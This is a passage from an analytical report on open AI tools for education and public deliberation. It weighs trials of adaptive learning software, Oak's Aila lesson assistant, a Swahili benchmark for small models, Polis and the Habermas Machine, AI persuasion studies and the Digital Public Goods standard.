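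In a later two-year trial in two schools, COVID-19 limited pupils to 13 months of interrupted lessons. The effects were still larger than in the eight-month trial, and more pupils reached the benchmarks for reading and maths. Across the trials in Malawi and other countries, the average advantage was more than three months in basic maths and more than four months in basic reading.

Imagine Worldwide acknowledges that absolute gains in the earlier trials were modest, even though the effect sizes were statistically significant. When nearly every pupil starts close to zero, scores vary so little that even a small gain, such as going from reading two words a minute to four, is large in standard deviations, although a child reading at that speed still can't follow a story.

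These trials were small, and the organisation that delivers the programme ran the later ones. A University of Chicago team is now leading a much larger trial, described in the AEA RCT Registry's *Last Mile Education Technology* (2026). Of the 348 schools it began with, the researchers randomly assigned 100 to a standard schedule of onecourse, 25 to a heavier one and 221 to carry on as usual, and left two out of the comparison. The trial is large enough to have a good chance of detecting an effect of 0.12 SD. The first follow-up survey was due in June 2026, and the trial continues until January 2028 so that the team can see what happens when Malawi's government takes over the programme.

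The standard schedule is 150 minutes a week, but the registry lists 27 hours for the year, which is less than 11 weeks at that rate. If pupils practise no more than that, the effect may well be smaller than in the earlier trials.

The software is a small part of what a school needs. Malawi's programme supplies solar power, tablets and training, and each school needs a roof that can hold the solar panels. To find ways to reduce equipment costs, EdTech Hub, a research partnership, tested onecourse in 24 schools for 12 weeks with one tablet per child, one tablet between two, or a projector for the whole class. Pupils' reading and maths improved with all three. A projector removes most of the adaptation to each child, so it is unclear how much that adaptation adds.

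### Do weaker pupils gain more from adaptive software?

In the trials of Gemini and Copilot in West Africa, stronger pupils gained more, but some adaptive software has helped weaker pupils more. *How Is AI Disrupting Teachers' Roles in Low- and Middle-Income Countries?* (Adam and Lester, 2026) cites a trial in India in which Chimple, another XPRIZE finalist, raised first-graders' maths scores by 0.35 SD, and the weakest pupils gained most. The paper reports the same pattern for Mindspark, the program in the Indian after-school study mentioned earlier.

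One plausible reason is that adaptive software finds exercises at the child's level, so the child doesn't have to think of a question or write one. This matters most for a pupil far behind the rest of the class. But the way schools share devices can undo this advantage. In Kenya, researchers studying a similar program, EIDU, warned that fast learners could use the devices more often than others.

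Openness probably isn't what makes these programs effective. Software from an Indian company, ConveGenius, raised maths scores by 0.43 standard deviations over about 17 months and cost $20 per pupil per year. Adam and Lester also point out that adaptive software was already promising before 2023, so when a developer adds generative AI and reports good results, those results may come from the older design.

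### ASSISTments: two trials of a free homework tool

ASSISTments is a free, non-profit maths website. Neil Heffernan, a computer scientist, built it in 2003 and runs it with Cristina Heffernan at Worcester Polytechnic Institute in Massachusetts. About 3,000 teachers and 130,000 pupils used it in the 2022–23 school year, according to The Hechinger Report's *The value of one-size-fits-all math homework*.

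Teachers often assign questions from the textbook they already use. Pupils type in their answers, find out immediately whether they are right, and can get hints if they need them. The teacher receives a report of the class's mistakes and can spend the next lesson on the questions that many pupils got wrong. Some exercises adapt to what each pupil has mastered, but much of the homework is the same for everyone.

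The first large trial of ASSISTments involved 2,850 seventh-graders in Maine. *Online Mathematics Homework Increases Student Achievement*, by Roschelle, Feng and colleagues, reports that the software raised scores on a standardised end-of-year test by 0.18 standard deviations. Pupils who had started with low scores benefited most, which narrowed the gap between them and higher-scoring pupils, according to WestEd's *Efficacy of ASSISTments Online Homework Support for Middle School Mathematics Learning*.

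Researchers then repeated the trial in North Carolina, partly because people wondered whether Maine's schools were unusual. They randomly assigned 63 schools, and the main analysis covered 9,073 pupils who were in seventh grade in 2019–20, about half of them economically disadvantaged. The pandemic closed schools that spring. On the state maths test a year later, which was the main measure, pupils from the ASSISTments schools scored 0.10 SD higher, according to Arnold Ventures' *A Replication Randomized Controlled Trial (RCT) of ASSISTments, an Online Study Tool*. The reported *p*-value of 0.01 implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.02 to 0.18 SD.

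That is about half the effect in Maine, but it doesn't mean the replication failed, because the Maine pupils took their test at the end of the programme, and gains from teaching programmes usually shrink once the programme stops. An effect still measurable a year later, on a state test that the tool's makers did not write, is stronger evidence than any of the chatbot trials has produced so far. *Technology-Based Support Shows Promising Long-Term Impact on Math Learning* (2025), a US government review by the What Works Clearinghouse, found that the trial met the Clearinghouse's standards without reservations.

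The Maine finding about pupils' starting levels did not replicate in North Carolina. There, the higher-scoring half of pupils seemed to gain more than the lower-scoring half, though the difference was only close to statistically significant (*p* < 0.10). A district that adopts ASSISTments to narrow its gap therefore can't rely on the Maine finding. Roschelle (2022) deposited the replication data in a university archive, so other researchers can look into this.

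The website is free, but the trial programme cost up to $100 per pupil. Teachers in North Carolina received training, and a local coach visited their classrooms about three times a year, according to the Institute of Education Sciences' *Efficacy of ASSISTments Online Homework Support for Middle School Mathematics Learning*. A school that only signs up for the website gets less than the trial tested, as would a clinic that installed AI Consult without Penda's coaches.

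### How Aila works, and which parts are open

Oak National Academy began in April 2020 as a source of online lessons for English schools during lockdown, and has been a public body since 2022. Its free assistant, Aila, helps teachers plan lessons. Oak National Academy's *Aila (Oak's AI Lesson Assistant)*, an official record from December 2024, describes how it works:

1. The teacher types a subject, age group or lesson title.
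2. The software searches Oak's library of about 10,000 lessons and shows the closest matches, which the teacher can use as a starting point.
3. It sends the teacher's messages, any lesson the teacher chose and a long set of instructions to GPT-4o.
4. GPT-4o drafts the plan in sections, such as prior knowledge, common misconceptions and a quiz. The teacher can edit each section or ask for changes.
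5. A separate language model checks the plan for unsafe content and can stop the lesson.
6. The teacher downloads the plan, slides, worksheet and quizzes, and edits them.

Aila uses two closed models, GPT-4o and one from the company Cohere that ranks the matching lessons, but nearly all of the rest of Aila is open. Oak publishes Aila's code under the MIT licence, which lets anyone reuse it, and its lessons under the UK's Open Government Licence, as it explained in Schools Week's *We're opening Oak up to help teachers and AI developers*. It has also released the tools it uses to check the quality of AI-written lessons. In September 2026, Aila still ran on OpenAI's models, though Oak was evaluating others, according to Oak National Academy's *Aila FAQs* (2026).

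Another country could therefore copy the code, replace the English lessons with its own and connect an open-weight model. It would first need a library of good lessons, which took far more work than the software. There is little sign that anyone has tried. Oak National Academy's page on the code-sharing site GitHub lists only four copies of Aila's code by other users. This is a rough guide at best, because developers can download the code without making a public copy.

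### What Aila did for teachers

In autumn 2025, the National Foundation for Educational Research, an independent evaluator, ran a ten-week randomised trial of Aila with 464 teachers of pupils aged 7 to 11 in 108 English schools. The trial's funder, the Education Endowment Foundation, published the results in *Does using Aila, an AI lesson-planning assistant, reduce the time teachers spend*. Teachers offered Aila spent about 2.5 hours a week preparing lessons, compared with 3.3 hours for the others, a saving of 49 minutes. Independent teachers judged the Aila group's materials to be no worse.

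Yet teachers used Aila for only about 7% of their lessons, and less as the weeks went on. *Can AI give teachers their Sunday nights back?* (Hills and Henkel, 2026) attributes the entire saving to those lessons. If a teacher gives 25 lessons a week, 7% is just under two lessons, so Aila would have to save about 28 minutes on each. That is plausible for a lesson planned from scratch, which is what Aila is for, but most lessons need much less preparation because teachers adapt what they already have.

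The time saving may also have other causes. Teachers recorded their own time in weekly diaries and knew which group they were in, so some with Aila may have reported less time because they expected to save it. The researchers asked both groups not to look for new materials on Oak's website, but teachers with Aila could still get Oak's lessons through the assistant, so some of the benefit might come from the open lessons rather than the closed model. A third group with Oak's website and no AI would have helped to separate the two effects.

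An earlier trial found that science teachers with ChatGPT spent 69% as long on preparation as a comparison group, compared with 76% for Aila. This doesn't show that ChatGPT saves more time, because the comparison groups differed. According to the Education Endowment Foundation, comparison teachers had to plan without AI in the ChatGPT trial but could use any AI tool except Aila in the Aila trial. The 49 minutes saved with Aila are therefore relative to what teachers would otherwise use, including other chatbots.

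New teachers and those less confident in their subject benefited most. If schools in poor areas have more of these teachers, Aila could help narrow the gap between schools. But the trial measured time and materials, not what pupils learned. It also took place in a country where teachers already have plenty of free lessons in their own language.

Many teachers in the trial preferred other AI tools, and Oak now offers its lesson library inside ChatGPT and Claude. Oak restricts this service to the UK where it can, according to Oak National Academy's *Bring Oak's curriculum into your AI tools*, so a teacher in Nairobi may not be able to use it. The licence still allows people anywhere to reuse the lessons, so a developer there could build on them freely.

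### Can small open models handle Swahili schoolwork?

A version of Aila for Tanzania that ran on a school's own computer would need a small open model that was good at Swahili. NileAGI, a group that works on locally run models, built the NILEAGI-SUB benchmark to test such models' Swahili. It contains 2,569 multiple-choice questions on grammar, vocabulary, comprehension and literature, drawn from the Swahili curriculum for the third year of primary school through the fourth year of secondary school.

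The team tested eight models with roughly 2 to 5 billion parameters, small enough for a single workstation. Random guessing would score 22.4%, so raw scores make the models look better than they are. If a model either knows an answer or guesses, the share it knows is

(score − 22.4) / (100 − 22.4)

| Model | Score (%) | Share known, after allowing for guessing (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B | 54.8 | 42 |
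| AfriqueQwen3.5-4B | 50.3 | 36 |
| AfriqueGemma-4B | 43.4 | 27 |
| Tiny Aya Earth | 41.4 | 24 |
| Tiny Aya Global | 40.7 | 24 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 35.4 | 17 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 29.1 | 9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 27.8 | 7 |

Even the best model can probably answer fewer than half of the questions without guessing, which is too few for an unsupervised Swahili tutor. Some models' scores may also be too high, since NileAGI hasn't checked whether any model was trained on the questions. However, the benchmark doesn't test how well a model explains maths or science in Swahili, and there are no comparison scores for pupils or large closed models.

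AfriqueQwen, a version of Qwen trained further on African languages, scored 15 points higher than the original. This fits the results from medicine, where fine-tuning greatly improved small open models in African languages. But the two models also received differently worded instructions, so NileAGI doesn't attribute the whole gap to training. Another regional model, Tiny Aya Earth, which is meant for West Asia and Africa, did not score significantly higher than Tiny Aya Global, and both scored well below Gemma, a general model from Google.

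For now, a village school without internet would probably be safer with software like onecourse. It can't answer pupils' questions, but people have written and checked every Swahili sentence in advance, so it can't make up grammar rules.

NileAGI has published the questions and code, so any developer can run the same test on a new model. But future models may train on the questions, so the team plans to keep a separate set private.

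### Reusing a trial without its model

Other researchers can reuse much of the work behind the Sierra Leone trial, even though its tutor ran on a closed model. Besides the playbook for quick trials, Google released a teacher-training guide that includes the study's protocols, according to Ghahramani. A ministry could therefore repeat the lessons with ordinary practice software instead of Gemini, which would help show how much of the gain came from the AI.

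Such materials could be especially useful to developers of free software, who seldom have money for a proper evaluation. The grant for the Aila project was £433,589. Adam and Lester find that many adaptive platforms in poorer countries publish their own usage figures but no independent evidence of learning, so governments have to guess which ones work. A playbook makes a trial cheaper to design, but someone still has to pay for the tests, travel and an independent evaluator.

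## Can open AI tools bring more people into public decisions?

Public meetings usually attract few people. Doug Gorman, who heads the government of Warren County, Kentucky, told Google Cloud that an ordinary town hall there might draw eight. Nearly 8,000 people took part in an online consultation the county held in early 2025. It ran on Polis, an open-source tool that, like the XPRIZE tablet programs, predates today's chatbots and can work without a language model. A Google AI tool then summarised what people had written. In separate experiments, Google researchers have used AI to draft statements that people with opposing views might all accept.

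### How Polis works

Small, Vendrov and colleagues (2023), in *Opportunities and Risks of LLMs for Scalable Deliberation with Polis*, describe a typical Polis conversation:

1. The organisers ask an open question, such as what should change in a town, and add a few statements so that the first visitors have something to vote on.
2. Participants see other people's statements and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass". They can also add statements of their own.
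3. Moderators remove statements that are abusive, off topic or too similar to earlier ones.
4. The software puts the votes in a table, with a row for each person and a column for each statement. Principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, turns the table into a flat map on which people who vote alike are close together.
5. A second method, k-means clustering, divides the people on the map into opinion groups.
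6. An automatic report lists the statements that best distinguish the groups, and those that every group tends to support.

The groups depend only on votes. Polis doesn't use anyone's age, party or income, or analyse the wording of the statements.

To find common ground, Polis gives each statement a score for "group-informed consensus". For each group, it adds 1 to the number of agreements, adds 2 to the number of votes, and divides the first by the second. It then multiplies the results for all the groups:

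score = (agreements₁ + 1)/(votes₁ + 2) × (agreements₂ + 1)/(votes₂ + 2) × …

The added numbers matter when few people have voted. A group with no votes counts as half in favour, and a group whose only vote is "agree" counts as two-thirds in favour instead of 100%.

Suppose there are two groups, of 100 and 20 people, and everyone votes on two statements:

| | Agree in the group of 100 | Agree in the group of 20 | Overall support | Score |
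|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement A | 90 | 2 | 92 of 120 (77%) | 91/102 × 3/22 ≈ 0.12 |
| Statement B | 65 | 13 | 78 of 120 (65%) | 66/102 × 14/22 ≈ 0.41 |

A simple vote would favour A, but B scores more than three times as high because most people in both groups support it. The Computational Democracy Project, the nonprofit that maintains Polis, designed the score this way. According to its *Group Informed Consensus*, even one small group united against a statement can keep its score low. Scores from different conversations aren't comparable, though, because each extra group lowers the product. Support of 70% in every group gives a score of about 0.49 with two groups and 0.34 with three.

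Openness helped Polis spread. Its creators released the code in 2016 after requests from Taiwan's government, according to Participedia's *Polis* (2023). The licence lets anyone run and change the software, but requires people who offer a modified version online to share their changes. Small and colleagues, several of whom work on Polis, report that Taiwan, Singapore and Finland have adopted it nationally.

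### Weaknesses in the score

A high score doesn't always mean that support is evenly spread. *The Structure of Bridging* (Blair, de Raaij and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that can be worked out for 100 voters in groups of 70 and 30. Two statements each have 60 supporters. The first is supported by 60% of each group, and the second by everyone in the smaller group but only 30 of the 70 people in the larger one. Leaving out the added 1 and 2, the first scores 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 and the second 0.43 × 1 = 0.43. Polis therefore ranks the second statement higher, even though most of the larger group doesn't support it. Remesh, another consultation platform, scores statements by their lowest level of support in any group, so it would rank the first higher.

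Blair and colleagues object mainly that Polis divides people into groups only once. If it groups a town's residents by their attitude to growth, a statement may score well because both groups support it, even if it divides homeowners from tenants. They propose splitting people by whether they approve of each of the other statements in turn, checking for support for the statement being scored on both sides of each split, and averaging the results.

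When some votes were missing, the new scores were much more reliable than Polis's. This matters in large conversations, where nobody can vote on every statement. In Warren County, the average participant voted on 131 statements, about 3% of the 3,940 on the final list.

### Who took part in Bowling Green?

Warren County expects its population to grow from about 150,000 to 233,000 by 2050. From 14 February to 17 March 2025, it asked people what the area around its main city, Bowling Green, should become. Innovation Engine, a local consultancy, ran the consultation with Google's Jigsaw unit and the Polis team. Its public report, *We Asked. You answered* (2025), counts 7,890 participants and 1,034,868 votes.

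That is about 5% of the county's population. Lukensmeyer (2026), in *Democracy in Practice*, gives 10%, which would be roughly right for the city alone. Even 5% is unusually high. Small and colleagues estimate that a similar exercise in a town like Bowling Green would normally attract 0.1% to 0.3% of residents, though a 2018 Polis conversation there drew about 3%.

The organisers stored no demographic data, so nobody can say exactly who was missing or check Lukensmeyer's claim that the participants "closely mirrored the community". The participants may also have included non-residents. Bowling Green Daily News' *BG 2050* reported that the invitation was open to adults who "live, work, play or stay" in the region.

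Lukensmeyer reports that outreach in Warren County began with clergy, teachers, business owners and other trusted people holding conversations in living rooms around the county. This may have brought in people who would have ignored an online advertisement. California made a similar effort after the Los Angeles fires of early 2025, offering internet access in community centres, printed materials and participation by phone, but people without a reliable connection or digital skills were still under-represented. Warren County probably didn't avoid this problem entirely.

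Language can exclude people as well. California's website worked in eight languages but didn't translate participants' comments, so someone could post an idea in Korean that most other participants couldn't read. A language model could now translate such comments cheaply. In a public consultation, this may be a better use of AI than writing summaries, if someone checks the translations.

The subjects people raised are only weak evidence of who took part. They submitted 330 ideas about entertainment venues and activities and 100 about affordable and subsidised housing, which might mean that people with secure homes were over-represented. But people on low incomes also want entertainment, and moderators had already removed many repeated ideas.

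A county could learn more by asking participants for their age group, neighbourhood and housing situation, and letting them decline. It could also choose participants at random. A national follow-up, "We the People", used the same platform with about 2,500 Americans. According to PBS's *What Could BG Be Goes Nationwide*, its organisers picked people at random from every congressional district and balanced the sample by age, race, education and party. People who aren't selected can't take part, so a county might reasonably run an open consultation alongside a random sample and compare the two.

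### What the AI summarised

Human moderators had shortened the list of statements before the AI sorted it. Horowitz (2025) reported in *BG 2050* that, with a week of the consultation left, participants had submitted about 5,500 statements and moderators had cut them to nearly 3,500, mainly because of repetition. Removing repeats saves voters time, but it also hides how many people independently thought of the same thing, and two statements that look alike to a moderator may differ in ways that matter to the people who wrote them.

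Jigsaw's Sensemaker then sorted the final list into 12 topics and 70 subtopics and wrote a summary. Sensemaker's code is open source, but in Bowling Green it ran on Gemini, a closed model. The published data may be more useful to outsiders than the code, because anyone can download the statements and votes, sort them with another model, and check whether they get the same themes.

Jigsaw's *Reimagining the Town Hall Meeting for the AI Age* claims that the tool produced useful findings "in minutes rather than months". Small and colleagues say that analysing a Polis conversation usually takes dozens of hours, so the tool probably saves less time than that claim implies, though this conversation was larger than most. Many small towns still couldn't afford that much of an experienced analyst's time.

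Weinberg (2026), in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, warns that automated summaries tend to lose uncommon views and make people sound more united than they are. Suppose 200 of 10,000 comments on a transport plan describe a problem in one immigrant neighbourhood. The summary may group them under a vague category such as "community impact", and an official who reads only the summary would then miss the problem.

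Something like this may have happened on a small scale in Bowling Green. Sensemaker put 21 ideas under "LGBTQ+ support", as many as under racial equity and slightly more than under accessibility or economic empowerment (18 each). The AI-written summary of the topic mentions the other three but not LGBTQ+ support. The phrase "welcoming and inclusive community" may cover it, but a county official could easily miss that. Readers can spot the omission only because the report also gives the number of ideas in each subtopic.

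*We Asked. You answered* marks its AI-written passages with an asterisk and tells readers to verify conclusions before using them to make decisions. Other organisers don't have to do the same because, according to Weinberg, there is no established certification standard for AI tools in public deliberation. He wants independent tests of whether these tools preserve rare and dissenting views as well as human analysts do, and he wants any tool that fails to be barred from public use.

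### What officials did with the results

The consultation fed into a longer planning project. About 100 volunteers, many of them local leaders, had been meeting in eight groups on subjects such as housing, public health and tourism. They reviewed the public's ideas, combined them with their own, and wrote recommendations. These became BG2050 Initiative's *BG2050 Strategic Plan* (2026), which has nine priorities and went to the county's governing body on 30 April 2026. The plan is now "the basis for a new comprehensive plan", according to Warren County Planning Commission's *Summer 2026 Newsletter* (2026).

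So officials didn't ignore the results, but it is hard to tell how much difference the public made. Gorman told the Bowling Green Daily News (*What Could BG Be?*) that over 80% of the feedback on redeveloping the riverfront was positive, and the riverfront is in the plan. The plan's first priority, a consistent story about the region for residents and outsiders, may partly reflect the 237 ideas about community pride and image. There were also 209 ideas about roads and traffic. The short descriptions of the nine priorities mention workers' transport needs but not congestion, which the comprehensive plan may cover later.

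Those descriptions give no vote totals, so a resident can't see which priorities came from the public and which from the volunteers. The volunteers might have recommended the riverfront anyway. To learn what its consultation changed, another county could ask its planning groups to write down their priorities before seeing the public's votes, and publish both lists.

Fort Collins, Colorado, gave residents more direct influence with far fewer participants. Lukensmeyer reports that 20 people, chosen by lottery to resemble the city's population, spent 30 hours over two weekends discussing how to use the site of a demolished stadium. The city paid them a small stipend and covered meals and childcare. The group proposed a mix of uses that no organised interest group had suggested, and voters later backed it in a citywide ballot. According to Weinberg, AI supported the wider project by helping the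 city analyse over 4,000 long responses from other residents.

### How the Habermas Machine drafts a statement

Small groups like the one in Fort Collins usually need a mediator. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested whether AI could do part of that job. They work mainly at Google DeepMind, and named their system the Habermas Machine after Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher of public debate. It works with groups of about five people:

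1. Each person privately writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model reads the opinions and drafts 16 possible group statements.
3. A second, smaller model predicts how each person would rank the 16 drafts.
4. The system treats the predicted rankings as votes and picks a winner. It repeats the process to produce several statements.
5. The participants rank these statements themselves and privately write criticisms of the winner.
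6. The system drafts new statements that take account of the criticisms. The participants rank these too, then choose between the original winner and the revised one.

The voting rule in step 4, the Schulze method, stops similar drafts from splitting the vote. Suppose three of the five people prefer a compromise to its only rival, but the model has written two slightly different versions of the compromise. If each person had one vote, those versions might get two votes and one, leaving the more popular version tied with the rival. The Schulze method avoids this by using each person's complete ranking of the drafts.

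### What the UK experiments found

The experiments involved 5,734 people in the UK. In one, 75 groups of six each had one member act as the mediator. Participants then compared that person's statement with the AI's and preferred the AI's 56% of the time.

The AI's lead was modest, and the human mediators weren't professionals, though they had some training and could earn a bonus for writing the preferred statement. The AI's statements were longer, averaging 126 words against 105, but participants still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers accounted for length. Speed is a bigger practical advantage, since the AI took seconds and people took several minutes.

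The criticisms improved the statements. Participants preferred the revised version in 64% to 68% of cases, and a further experiment confirmed that this wasn't just because they saw it later. The revisions also gave more weight to dissenters, who made up 29% of their groups on average. Their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones.

Groups were slightly less divided afterwards. The researchers measured agreement as the larger side's share of the group minus the smaller side's, so a four-to-one split scores 60 points and a three-to-two split scores 20. The average rose by about eight points. One person joining the majority in a group of five adds 40 points, so the rise is equivalent to roughly one such switch in every five discussions. Agreement didn't change in groups that only read each other's opinions.

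Mediation itself may explain this convergence better than AI does. In an exploratory analysis, views also converged when the group had preferred the human mediator's statement. A town that already has good mediators might therefore save time by using the software but gain little else.

The researchers also ran an online citizens' assembly with a representative sample of 200 people from the UK. Over three weekly sessions, support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%. Views on Brexit didn't change. The participants heard no expert witnesses, and the system can't check facts, so it may produce a well-written statement of a false belief the group already held.

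Tessler and colleagues have published their questions and the human feedback they used to train and test the system. They don't list the trained weights among the released materials, and both of the system's models are versions of Chinchilla, a closed DeepMind model. Another team could use the feedback to fine-tune an open-weight model. Fine-tuning seems to matter, because the fine-tuned Chinchilla did better than Gemini 1.5 Pro, a larger and newer model that was given only instructions.

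### Is agreement the same as deliberation?

The participants in these experiments never spoke to each other. Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?* (2025), argues that the process therefore lacks what is central to deliberative democracy, where free and equal citizens justify their views to one another in public. With the Habermas Machine, each person interacts privately with software and can only write opinions and rate drafts, and the goal is agreement. An AI model wrote the questions based on examples from the researchers, who removed questions likely to provoke offensive comments.

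Tessler and colleagues accept part of this criticism, acknowledging that private mediation lacks body language and the chance to form relationships. But they reply that a group statement can describe a disagreement fairly, so people can endorse it without all holding the same opinion.

How much the objection matters depends on what the software replaces. The thousands of people who answer an online consultation don't talk to each other anyway, and a statement they can criticise and revise gives them more influence than a survey would. Replacing the conversation in a citizens' assembly would be a much greater loss. The people in Fort Collins found a plan that no organised group had put forward, and they might not have found it if each had just written a paragraph without talking to the others. An assembly could still use the software at the end to draft a report for its members to debate.

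So far, the Habermas Machine has worked only with groups of about five. Its developers think newer models could handle hundreds of people, but they haven't tested this. The method would also be harder to apply fairly, because a statement that leaves out ten people's views can win much more easily in a group of 500.

### Would AI put people off taking part?

Most public consultations are voluntary, but people in an experiment have already agreed to take part. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in deliberation*, asked whether mentioning AI would put people off joining. In February 2025, they surveyed 1,850 adults in Germany, chosen to be representative of the population. Each respondent read descriptions of six tasks in a public discussion, such as summarising arguments or checking facts, with three randomly assigned to AI and three to people. Respondents were asked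 how interested they would be in joining the discussion.

Interest was 0.30 points lower when AI did the task (95% interval 0.26 to 0.34). This is about 0.15 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 44th. Respondents also expected the discussion to be worse. They were especially wary of AI that summarised or organised arguments, as Sensemaker does, but accepted AI fact-checkers about as readily as human ones.

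The drop in interest varied widely with people's views of AI. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch found that it grew by 0.13 points for each extra point on their scale of concern about AI's risks. The drop would be about 0.47 points for someone one standard deviation more worried than average, and 0.13 points for someone one standard deviation less worried. People who saw large benefits in AI showed little or no reluctance.

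Jungherr and Rauchfleisch warn that this could create a new "deliberative divide" based on attitudes to AI, not on education or income. Their data support the possibility but don't show that it has happened, because they measured interest in an imaginary event, and many people who say they are interested in a public meeting never go. Income and education made no clear difference to interest in their survey, perhaps because saying yes took no effort. In real consultations, where people have to give up an evening, those factors may matter more than opinions about AI.

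The gap would distort results most when the subject is AI itself. If a council used AI to run a consultation on whether schools should buy AI tutors, the people most opposed would be the most likely to stay away, so the results would overstate support. The same absences would probably matter less in a consultation about parks.

Participation in Bowling Green suggests that reluctance to join a consultation that uses AI needn't be overwhelming, but without a comparison group we can't tell how many people the AI put off. A council could test this by randomly sending residents one of two invitations, one saying that AI will summarise their comments and the other that staff will, and then doing what each invitation says. It could compare how many people respond to each, along with their ages and neighbourhoods. Not mentioning the AI might raise attendance, but people have a right to know how the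 council will handle what they write.

Open software might reassure some doubters, particularly those who distrust large technology companies. The German survey didn't test this, because its descriptions left out who owned the AI and whether outsiders could inspect it.

### Persuasion and wrong voting information

A model that can draft a statement for people who disagree may also be good at changing their minds. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. The researchers came from the UK government's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford.

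Hidden persuasion seems much weaker. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, November 2026) reports an experiment with 3,160 people in which, for eight weeks, a chatbot covertly argued against users' views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Opinion moved by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 after a single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly. The experiment gives little support to the fear that everyday chatbot use will gradually reshape people's politics, though a one-point shift could still decide a close election if a popular chatbot had the same effect on millions of voters.

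AI may sway people more in public consultations than in everyday chats, because everyone is thinking about the issue and discussing the AI's text. Tessler and colleagues checked for this in their citizens' assembly and found no clear sign that groups moved towards a position because the AI's statements favoured it. This is reassuring, but the system's designers wanted it to be fair. A government or company that wanted a particular result could instruct the model differently, and participants would see only a reasonable-sounding draft.

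Openness helps with part of this risk. If organisers publish the instructions, the original comments and the rejected drafts, journalists and opponents can look for a slant, even when the model is closed. But open weights let a campaign fine-tune its own persuasive chatbot and run it where no AI company can monitor or stop it.

Chatbots can also mislead voters without anyone intending it. In an AP-NORC poll before the US midterm elections of November 2026, 21% of adults said they had used AI, or planned to use it, to learn about a candidate or ballot issue (*Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, October 2026). NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (November 2026) reports a test of seven chatbots by the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. In October, 14% of the chatbots' answers about how to vote were wrong or out of date. The rate was about one in three for Claude,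 one in four for Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT, all of which run on closed models.

Anthropic, which makes Claude, said that some safeguards may have been switched off because part of the test used its developer interface. The nonprofit says it got comparable results on the ordinary website. Microsoft says it has since improved Copilot's election answers.

These mistakes are easier to prevent than persuasion, because election offices already publish the correct dates and places. A chatbot could look them up or send the user to the official page. Until chatbots do this reliably, the people most at risk are probably first-time voters and people voting in a new district, who have the most reason to ask and are least likely to notice a wrong deadline.

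## What keeps open AI from the people it is meant for?

Governments could adopt Polis partly because its code is free and runs on ordinary web servers. An AI model is harder to adopt, and very few have met the digital public goods standard, the main international test for free public technology. In June 2026, the United Nations University published Stinckwich and colleagues' study of AI systems as digital public goods, which the Asian Development Bank had commissioned. Its foreword said that "not a single AI system has been formally recognized" under the standard.

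That is now out of date, and it may have been wrong at the time. The Digital Public Goods Alliance's *DPG Registry* lists three AI systems among its 243 goods. The study's own summary says "very few" systems meet the standard, and the press release, UN ODET's *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods Report* (2026), says "few". In early 2026, the Alliance's *2025 DPG Ecosystem Report* said it had yet to find an AI system that met the standard, so the Alliance probably recognised all three this year.

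### What the standard asks for

Norway, Sierra Leone, UNICEF and an Indian think tank started the Alliance in 2019. Its standard has nine requirements. A product must be relevant to the UN's development goals, have an approved open licence, have a clear owner and come with documentation. It mustn't depend on a closed component unless an open one could easily replace it. Users must be able to extract non-personal data. The product must also comply with privacy law, follow open standards and be designed to do no harm. Recognition lasts a year, after which the Alliance reassesses the product.

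The Alliance has accepted AI systems since May 2025. Mirón Torres (2025), its chief technology officer, explains in *AI systems as digital public goods* that developers must release the system's code, weights, and all training and testing data under open licences. They must also describe the system's known weaknesses and how they tested it for bias and other harms.

The data rule excludes most of the models in this report. Google keeps the training data of its Gemma models secret, so a system built on them, such as PROMPTS or EaseHealth, can't qualify. MeditronFO's developers released far more, but publishers' licences stopped them from sharing the medical guidelines they used. Even Apertus, the fully open Swiss model that MeditronFO's largest version builds on, might not qualify. Its developers used only publicly available sources, according to swiss.tech's *Switzerland launches its first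 open and transparent AI model*, but publicly available text doesn't necessarily have an open licence.

Publishing a model's weights can breach a privacy agreement, which is why the GlobMed team did not release its fine-tuned medical models. Reviewers also can't predict what a model will do by reading its code, as they often can with ordinary software. Much of the harm depends on where people use the model, as with GPT-4o's mistakes about blood oxygen in Nairobi.

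An expert group that the Alliance ran with UNICEF had recommended that developers publish as much data as they could and offer samples, synthetic data or controlled access for the rest. The Alliance chose instead to require them to publish all of it. Gimpel and Mirón Torres (2026) admit in *Navigating Alignment in AI Systems as DPGs* that this excludes some useful systems trained on sensitive data, but argue that a looser rule would gradually erode the label's meaning. Stinckwich and colleagues would rather describe how open each system is and let those who look after sensitive data control access to it.

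The strict rule seems to suit auditors better than clinics. An auditor looking for planted falsehoods needs the training data, while a health ministry mainly needs to know whether it can run, adapt and afford the model. A model trained on private hospital records could meet the ministry's needs and still fail the standard. The Alliance is reviewing the rule this year.

### What 20 interviews and 37 survey replies can show

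Stinckwich and colleagues interviewed 20 specialists and surveyed 37, from richer and poorer countries. Nine of the 20 interviewees wanted a separate definition for AI, four opposed one, and seven preferred to extend the existing definition. The researchers chose the interviewees for their expertise, so these counts are weak evidence of opinion in general. The reasons the interviewees gave are more useful. One, for example, pointed out that a model used in Asian countries might not work in Western ones because of bias.

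In the survey, "free of charge" had the lowest average rating of the proposed attributes, at 4.03 out of 5. Respondents from countries less prepared for AI rated it higher than the others did. That difference is plausible, but each group contained only a few people. The study also maps the correlations between the attributes' ratings. With 37 people, a correlation has to exceed about 0.32 to be distinguished from chance, and a map with many correlations will probably include some flukes. Neither method can measure how many clinics lack power or staff, because the researchers asked specialists about AI policy and didn't survey clinics.

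### Power, connections and chips

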